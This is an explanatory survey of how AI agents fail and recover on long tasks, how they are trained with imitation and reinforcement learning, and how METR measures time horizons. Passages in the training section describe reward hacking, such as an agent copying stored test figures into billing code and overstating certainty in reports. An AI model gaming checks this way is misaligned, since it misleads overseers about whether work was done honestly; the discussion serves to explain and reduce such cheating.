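Language models are still unreliable at finding the step where a run went wrong. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked models to name the earliest step that caused a run to fail. On records averaging nine steps, the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, named the right step 52% of the time. On records averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 39%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25%. The percentages imply only 28 of these longer records, so small differences between models mean little. The best method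 in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, had scored 8.77% on the longer kind of record.

Smaller models' internal activity seems to contain more information about mistakes than their answers do. Qwen2.5 7B named the right step in at most 14% of the short records, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity found it in 48%. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, which may explain some of its advantage.

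Finding the error that made a run fail is difficult partly because it may not be the first one in the record. Barke and colleagues looked for the first error that an agent never recovered from. In one run, an agent failed to open a file with its web browser but solved the problem by switching to a file reader. The run failed only later, when the agent invented a file path.

Their software generates checks for each run and gives any violations to a language model that acts as judge. For example, when a shopping agent reported that 11 T-shirt options were available, the software recounted them in the shop's data. On customer-service tasks, giving GPT-5 these violations raised its accuracy in finding the decisive step from 29.9% to 42.7%. The checks could also mislead the judge. In one run, the agent planned its work as if it had downloaded a PDF, which it had not. The checks drew attention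 to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, and the judge attributed the failure to the filter.

### Undoing the damage

How much an agent can undo depends on what it has done. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes reversible actions, such as clearing a draft, from compensatable ones, such as sending a notification that a second message can cancel, and irreversible ones, such as deleting an account's archives. The billing agent's invoices are compensatable at best. If it had emailed one customer's address to another, the disclosure would be irreversible.

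Software can always roll an agent's record back to an earlier point, but *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that it can only partly restore the outside world. If the billing agent were rolled back to step 9, it might therefore send all 200 invoices again. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a restored agent can continue from beliefs and outside effects that never existed together. Keeping a list of outside actions that the rollback doesn't erase would help prevent this.

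Few systems are built to catch and repair mistakes before they spread. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback. Most of these couldn't undo effects outside the agent.

An older idea from databases is to divide a long process into small actions and pair each one with a second action that compensates for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to agents and requires explicit authorization for any action that has no compensating action. The shop could let its agent prepare invoices freely but require it to get permission before sending them. The agent would then have a reason to finish its tests before asking.

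### Continuing or starting again

After a repair, an agent can continue from the last sound point or start again. Mazaheri (2026), in *REPOT*, compared the two by planting a wrong move in 550 planning puzzles and asking a model to take over:

| What the model was given | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the error | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| An error message | 20.7% | 3.1% |
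| The error, a verified position and the legal moves, to continue from there | 80.7% | 59.6% |
| The same information, but starting again | 82.4% | 94.5% |

An error message alone helped little, because the model still didn't know the puzzle's state. When the models were told the state, Gemini did about equally well whether or not it started again, but GPT-5.4 mini did much better when it started again.

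Results were more mixed when the models had to recover from their own mistakes. On another set of puzzles, Gemini solved 87.7% when it could continue from its last valid move after a failure and 84.1% when it started over. GPT-5.4 mini without thinking did better starting over, solving 68% compared with 61.4% when it continued. Mazaheri's explanation is that continuing helps when a model's first attempt contains a long stretch of good work, while a weaker model may do better by discarding its early choices.

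Taking over a failed run also seems to require different skills from starting a new one. In *Recovery-Bench*, agents began with the files and records left by failed runs. GPT-5 did relatively poorly on these computer tasks when it started fresh, but significantly better when it took over another agent's failed run.

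## How are models trained for long tasks?

Developers typically train an agent first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, as *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) notes. During imitation, the model learns to predict what an expert did, so it sees few of the mistakes it will later make itself. During reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts.

### Learning from an expert's examples

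To train a model by imitation, developers collect trajectories from skilled people or a stronger model. Suppose a model learns to steer a car in a racing game this way. The expert keeps to the middle of the track, so the examples mostly show what to do there. Eventually the model steers slightly wrong and ends up near the edge. It has seen few examples from there, so it is more likely to steer wrong again.

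Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much such errors can cost. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the model departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of ε in the situations the expert meets. The chance that it leaves the expert's path at some point is at most Tε. After that it might do as badly as possible at every step, which costs at most T. Therefore

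extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

With an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for one of 200 steps. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the limits would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The formula describes the worst case. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), some problems do show this quadratic growth. A model that can return to familiar situations will do better. The formula also assumes that penalties add up from step to step. If an agent either passes or fails, the penalty for the whole task is at most 1, so the limit is Tε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

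Even when errors add up, the extra error can grow in proportion to a task's length rather than quadratically. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves this for a given number of examples under four conditions: the same network chooses the action at every step, its training uses the logarithmic penalty that is standard for language models, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the network is capable of copying the expert exactly. Language models meet the first two conditions. But a small model copying a large one may be unable to match it, and an expert that is itself a language model often acts differently on different tries.

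### Learning from one's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The model acts, and developers ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the model reaches. They add these answers to the training examples, retrain the model and repeat. In the racing game, the examples soon include the edge of the track and how the expert would steer back from it.

With enough rounds of this, the limit on the extra cost becomes roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations that arise during training and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the limit grows only in proportion to the task's length. If the mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

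Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the method to small programming agents. At each turn, either the student or a larger teacher model acted, and the teacher's share of the turns fell as training went on. The teacher also supplied its own choice at every turn for the student to learn from. The table shows how many of 466 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified the students then solved:

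| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher scores each token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With DAgger, the smaller student made about 18 more repairs than with the next best method, and the larger student made about 17 more. The low scores for reinforcement learning are weak evidence about that method in general, because it used only 293 training tasks, compared with 2,338 for the others.

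*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) points out that a teacher's advice can also become unreliable in the odd situations a student creates. Developers of the strongest models also have no stronger model to use as a teacher. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it needs only a way to score the result.

### Reinforcement learning on whole runs

One round of training works like this:

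1. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting point.
2. A program checks each final result and assigns a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that the actions in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
5. The adjusted model attempts the next tasks.

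Many developers make the comparison with a formula from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that 16 of 64 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is 7.9, so a rare success has a strong influence. If all the attempts fail or all pass, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that group.

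Training can also include compaction, as it did for GLM-4.5-Air. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor says the model can learn from runs much longer than its context window because it summarizes its own work during training.

### One reward for hundreds of actions

Basic GRPO gives every action in a run the same advantage. If an agent makes 299 sensible choices and then deletes the wrong file, training makes all 300 choices less likely. If it makes forty pointless searches but still passes, training makes those searches more likely. Working out how much each action contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

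Comparing many runs can show which choices help, because other differences between the runs average out. Suppose running the tests before finishing raises an agent's chance of success from 20% to 30%. Most runs that include the tests still fail, and many that skip them pass, so the benefit shows up only over many runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that longer runs make this harder, because a single reward covers more choices without showing which mattered. The survey also mentions an experiment in which agents given only a final reward settled into repeating safe actions.

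Reinforcement learning can make an agent better at whole tasks without improving its individual steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B's next actions in the same situations before and after training. In a programming task, the trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of situations. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, it was better in 42.8%.

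The pattern reversed when the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand. The trained model then chose better in 67.3% of situations in the programming task and 65.7% in the game. Starting from the same errors, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% before training. This may be because the model practiced on its own mistakes during training. Similar practice may be one reason thinking models resisted their earlier errors in the running-total task.

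An agent that relies on recovering from mistakes needs enough turns to do so. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, training helped less, and on some tasks the original model did better than the trained one. Varying the turn limit during training reduced this problem. The problem is more serious for agents that take irreversible actions, such as payments.

### The shortage of successes

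An agent can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose that it carries out each step correctly 99% of the time, and that any error fails the task:

| Steps in the task | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average attempts per success | Groups of 64 with no success | Groups of 8 with no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 1.7 | Practically none | 0.06% |
| 200 | 13% | 7.5 | 0.01% | 32% |
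| 500 | 0.7% | 152 | 66% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 99.7% | 99.97% |

On 500-step tasks, the agent learns nothing from about two thirds of groups of 64 attempts, even though 99% of its steps are right. Longer tasks also take more steps per success. If every attempt runs to the end, one success takes about 76,000 steps on 500-step tasks, compared with about 83 on 50-step tasks.

If the agent practises on shorter tasks until its step accuracy reaches 99.5%, it will succeed in 8% of its attempts at 500-step tasks, and fewer than 1% of groups of 64 attempts will contain no success. This is why developers use a curriculum, in which tasks get longer as the agent improves.

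### Training on longer and longer tasks

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built a curriculum by chaining school mathematics problems, so that one answer feeds into the next problem. In one chain, Weng earns $10 for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money, and her parents and grandparents give her $15 and $30, so she still needs $5. That five becomes the number of pages in a letter James writes to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. Training rewards only the correct final answer, 1,040.

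The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. They compared this with other ways of spending the same amount of computation:

| Training | 1 problem | 3 problems | 5 problems | 6 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
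| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

Training only on chains of five made the model slightly worse at them, as expected if it almost never earned a reward. But after training on a random mixture of lengths, the model did even worse and solved no chains of five, although the mixture included plenty of short ones. Too few rewards therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the order of training seems to matter too.

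Getting better at single problems barely helped with chains. If errors were independent, a model that solves 86% of single problems would solve 47% of chains of five, but the best one solved 9.8%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. The substituted numbers may also make the later problems harder. The curriculum also improved scores on some unrelated tests. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, it raised the score from 5.1% to 10.5%, while ordinary training on single problems raised it to 6.9%.

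Motwani and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of training, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with task length if training uses only full-length tasks. With a curriculum, it grows much more slowly, as a power of the length. The proof assumes that the AI system masters each length before moving on and doesn't forget the earlier ones.

Real projects are harder to chain together than school problems, but developers can lengthen them in other ways. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for very long research and machine-learning tasks. The agent first learned by imitation from long trajectories, which the researchers had cut into overlapping pieces that each kept the beginning of the task. They then trained it further, extending its time limit in stages.

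### Rewards along the way

Intermediate rewards are another way to address the shortage. An agent moving a database might get a reward for each table that passes a check, so it would still learn how to move the other tables from a run that fails at the last one. These rewards also help with credit assignment, because they show roughly where a run went wrong. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in their model, correct rewards for every step reduce the number of attempts needed about as much as a curriculum does.

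Correct rewards are hard to get. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move, and rewards based on these values helped, especially when the agent had few turns. In a test of tool use, where nobody could calculate the value of each step, methods that estimated it did about as well as a single reward at the end.

### Starting from partly finished work

An agent can also practise the end of a task without completing the beginning. If it makes an error at step 451 of 500, the software can restore the state after step 450 and let the agent try again. With 99% accuracy per step, the agent has a 60% chance of finishing from there, compared with 0.7% from the start.

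In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to train Qwen3.8-27B on software tasks. After each turn, their system saves the agent's record and its files. If the agent's first two attempts both fail, the model reviews them with the test results, picks points to resume from, and writes a new next action for each point. The agent then continues without further help. The training data leaves out the review, so the model learns to make the better choice without seeing the test results.

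| | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% |

Each training step also took 2.28 hours instead of 3.77. On DeepSWE, the trained model solved only about four more of the 113 tasks than the original model, so the other two results are stronger evidence. Ordinary GRPO made the model worse on two of the three tests.

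Returning to an earlier point isn't enough if the agent repeats its mistake. In a separate test of the search method, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of DeepSWE tasks in one attempt, 49.6% when it could resume from earlier points in its failed attempts, and 85.8% when it also began each new attempt with the action written during the review. These figures don't measure what the model can do unaided, because the reviews drew on test results, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from knowing what to change.

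### Do the gains carry over to longer tasks?

After training on chains of at most five problems, the *h1* model had a success rate of only 2% to 4% on chains of six to eight. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a sharper drop. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned four-step workflows by imitation and completed all 20 test tasks of that length, but only 5 of 20 tasks with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. The same kind of model completed 17 of 20 sixteen-step tasks when trained on workflows of that length, so the longer tasks were within its ability.

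Training at a fixed length can discourage a model from working longer. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) points out that a model earns rewards only for attempts that finish within the training limit, so it learns to stop near that limit even when it is later allowed to go further. Raising the limit makes training much more expensive.

Longer training examples can also teach an agent to carry on for too long, so it has to learn when to stop. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), doubling the training length reduced success on a text-editing task from 5 of 8 attempts to 3 of 8, though this is a small sample. The average run grew from 13 rounds to 23. On another easy task, agents often produced a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it.

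### What can a program check?

Reinforcement learning requires scoring many attempts: 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each produce 64,000 results. Software tests can score code automatically. A person who took 20 minutes per result, about as long as annotators in an earlier example took to diagnose a failed run, would need more than 21,000 hours. Judging a business plan or a research proposal may take even longer, experts may disagree, and the real outcome may not be known for years. This is one reason to expect agents to improve faster at programming than at work that calls for judgment.

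Developers can train a second model to grade the agent's work, but the agent may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided such graders when it trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, and used fixed rules to check the answers and their format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's explanation that learned graders may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. For the later model R1, DeepSeek kept the rules for reasoning but added learned graders for helpfulness and safety in the final stage, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated.

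Automatic checks can be flawed too. Suppose a billing program has to pass a test that compares its totals with stored figures. An agent could write the program properly, or it could copy the stored figures into the code. Both attempts earn a reward of 1, so training reinforces both.

Long tasks make this worse because honest success is rare. Suppose an agent tries a 50-step shortcut in 1% of its attempts and otherwise does the full 500 steps of work. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the shortcut succeeds in about 0.6% of all attempts and the honest work in about 0.65%, so nearly half of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If the honest work also took 50 steps, only 1% of the rewarded attempts would be cheats. A curriculum or a later starting point makes honest success more common, so it can reduce cheating as well as speed up learning. Developers can also keep the stored figures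 where the agent can't read them. It is harder to protect a written report this way, because the shortcut may be to sound more certain than the evidence allows.

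## How is the length of task an AI can finish measured?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon because ordinary tests can't compare models of very different ability. A test that challenges this year's models is far too hard for models from five years ago, and next year's models may get nearly everything right. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts all these models on one scale, from a few seconds to many hours.

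### Timing people

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks, mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Software scores the results.

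METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it estimates the length.

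The times depend on who does the work and on their incentives. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR pays the professionals $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than everyone else, which shortens the times. But the professionals are unfamiliar with each project, which makes them slower. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

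### Fitting the curve

In the 2025 paper, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as either a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a score, the researchers set the pass mark at human level, so an agent that got most of the way there still failed. They also gave less weight to similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, so that a family of nine counted as much as three unrelated tasks.

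The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% to near 0% in an S shape as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and β are the values that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. How steeply p falls as t increases depends on β. Under this formula, every doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor.

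Suppose that an agent attempts five tasks at each of five lengths, eight times each:

| Task length | Successes in 40 runs | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 38 | 95% | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 31 | 77.5% | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 9 | 22.5% | 20% |
| 1,024 minutes | 2 | 5% | 6% |

The best fit has h = 64 minutes and β close to 1. When β is 1, the odds of success are h / t. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% time horizon is 64 / 4 = 16 minutes. These invented results resemble those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

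Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, the 50% and 80% horizons can't vary freely. Suppose a new version of the agent matches the old one on the three shorter lengths but succeeds in 16 runs at 256 minutes and 12 at 1,024 minutes. Its 50% horizon rises from 64 minutes to about 138, but its 80% horizon falls from 16 minutes to 13 because the whole curve has become flatter. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, acknowledged this problem in January 2026 in a list of limitations on METR's website. He would prefer a more flexible curve but says METR has too few tasks to fit one with many more adjustable numbers.

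The curve also doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, calls the curve a convenient form that doesn't describe how a model's reasoning gets worse on harder problems. The half-life model does propose an explanation, since it derives its curve from a constant risk of failure.

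### What does a ten-hour time horizon mean?

A time horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can run unattended for ten hours. An agent can also run for days without having a long horizon, for example if it is stuck in a loop.

A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours can succeed consistently on some ten-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had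 been independent and success had depended only on the model and the task's length. Retrying a failed task with the same agent therefore often doesn't help.

Kwa points out that some tasks are only worth automating if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. But METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks. Kwa estimates that doing so would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost all free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score more than 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

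### The estimates so far

The first paper found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set to 228 tasks and moved the tests to different software. The table compares some of the estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | First estimate | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
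|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | March 2025 | 5 minutes (3–10) | 4 minutes (2–7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 hours (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |

METR calculates these intervals by drawing thousands of random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and fitting the curve to each. The intervals overlap so much that small differences between models mean little. Kwa wrote that Claude Opus 4.5's "true" horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

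The new tasks changed the trend as well as the individual estimates. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 dropped from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days on the new ones, because the estimates for GPT-4 fell while those for recent models rose. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. But most of the tasks are the same in both versions (Zhao counts 155 in common), so the two trends don't independently confirm each other.

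Strong models are harder to measure. If an agent fails few of the available tasks, its success curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest ones, and a handful of results can move that point a long way. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests included 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

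METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended work that calls for judgment. Faisal, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks about a working week long, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

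A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is much shorter than the first paper's 212 days but within the range of 107 to 161 days that *Time Horizon 1.1* gave for the period since 2023. Horizons grow about threefold in a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months.

Forecasts based on the slower rate now look too cautious. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to predict that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, horizons would pass 167 hours in the summer of 2027. But forecasts that correct for the slower rate can be too high. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6,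 Cotra expected more than 100 hours. The reported horizon of about 40 hours is closer to the first forecast, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

### What improved?

Kwa and colleagues also had people read the records of failed runs and sort them by the main cause of failure:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
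| Giving up or submitting without checking | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The clearest change is that o1 rarely repeated a failed action. The researchers concluded that better recovery from mistakes was one reason for longer horizons, along with better reasoning and use of tools. Because o1 had solved more of the easier tasks, the tasks it failed were harder, so the rise in premature endings doesn't necessarily mean that it was more inclined to give up.

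### How much do errors in the human times matter?

METR treats each task's human time as exact, though it may come from two or three people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 4 and 23 hours.

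The trend is more robust because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is also twice as long, but the time it takes for horizons to double is the same.

Failed attempts by people are one source of such errors. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours, but METR leaves that attempt out of the average. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Kwa defends leaving failures out, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

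An error that affects only the long tasks would distort the trend. Suppose two models released 16 months apart have horizons of 1 hour and 16 hours. The horizon doubled four times, or once every four months. If METR has overestimated the length of the long tasks and the second model's horizon is really 8 hours, the horizon doubled only three times, or once every 5.3 months.

This kind of error would be hard to detect in *Time Horizon 1.1*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that the longest time it had measured was 18.5 hours. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The long-run trend is less sensitive to such errors. Kwa notes that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000,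 or about 13 doublings, so gaining or losing one doubling would change the average doubling time by only about 8%.

Another possible bias, raised by ErnestScribbler, is that the harder tasks went to more skilled people. METR's public data can't rule this out. These people would finish faster, which would make the hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR would then be underestimating both the strongest models' horizons and how fast horizons are growing.

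### Is a tenfold increase always the same amount of progress?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task becomes harder for an AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard the questions are and how able the candidates are. They treated the 26 models as the candidates and METR's 228 tasks as the questions.

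Tasks that take people longer were generally harder for the models, but difficulty barely rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new method gave substantially different estimates, some outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincided. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. So METR's chart seems to track ability well even where its times in minutes are misleading, and Nguyen and Fithian don't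 dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another, because a small rise in score may reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. This means they can't be used to determine, for example, whether progress is speeding up. Time horizons partly avoid this problem, since an hour of work means something outside the test. But the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that equal increases in human time can correspond to very unequal increases in difficulty.

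There may be other flat stretches among longer tasks. If 80-hour tasks were barely harder for AI than 40-hour ones, a slight improvement could double a model's horizon. On a steep stretch, a model could improve a great deal while its horizon hardly moved. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking for both whenever testers add longer tasks, as METR has now done.

### Other kinds of work

A model's time horizon depends on the kind of work. When METR extended its method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics and software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because models processed images poorly. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in programming would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes for screen-based tasks. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at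 about two minutes. These comparisons date from 2025 and January 2026, and newer models may have narrowed the gaps.

The time a task takes a person sometimes doesn't predict how difficult it is for an AI. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test, which consists of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no correlation with whether a model succeeded, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. Kwa says the reason is still unknown.

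METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, novel situations and real-time coordination. The average was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points.

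But agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points in a little over two years. This suggests the trend may hold for somewhat messier work, even if the horizons are shorter. It is weak evidence about work as messy as writing a research paper, because METR had no tasks like that.

### Tasks that take weeks or months

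Cotra questions whether time horizons still make sense once tasks take several weeks. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour bug fix, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But during a month's work on an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the page for managing stock. A long project may therefore be a collection of shorter tasks, and Cotra says very few tasks seem to inherently take a year.

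If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size by dividing them into such tasks. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. Still, agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so the approach might work for many software projects.

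One of Cotra's colleagues suggests measuring a task by how many days a large team would need. If one person would take 100 days to build a program and a well-organized team would take 20, the 20-day figure better reflects how long the chain of dependent steps is. Human working hours also include work that could be done in parallel.

Kwa notes that most projects that take people months involve other people, but METR's tasks up to January 2026 were all self-contained, with no back-and-forth with a person. The tasks therefore couldn't show whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager or that it can do the whole project alone.

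### Counting steps instead of hours

Other tests measure length by the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. *LongCoT* has 2,500 problems that need long chains of written reasoning. When it was released in April 2026, the best model solved fewer than 10% of them, but that result is too old to show what the leading models can do now. *UltraHorizon*, the 2025 benchmark by Luo and colleagues, measures the length of an agent's work by how many actions the agent takes and how much text it processes.

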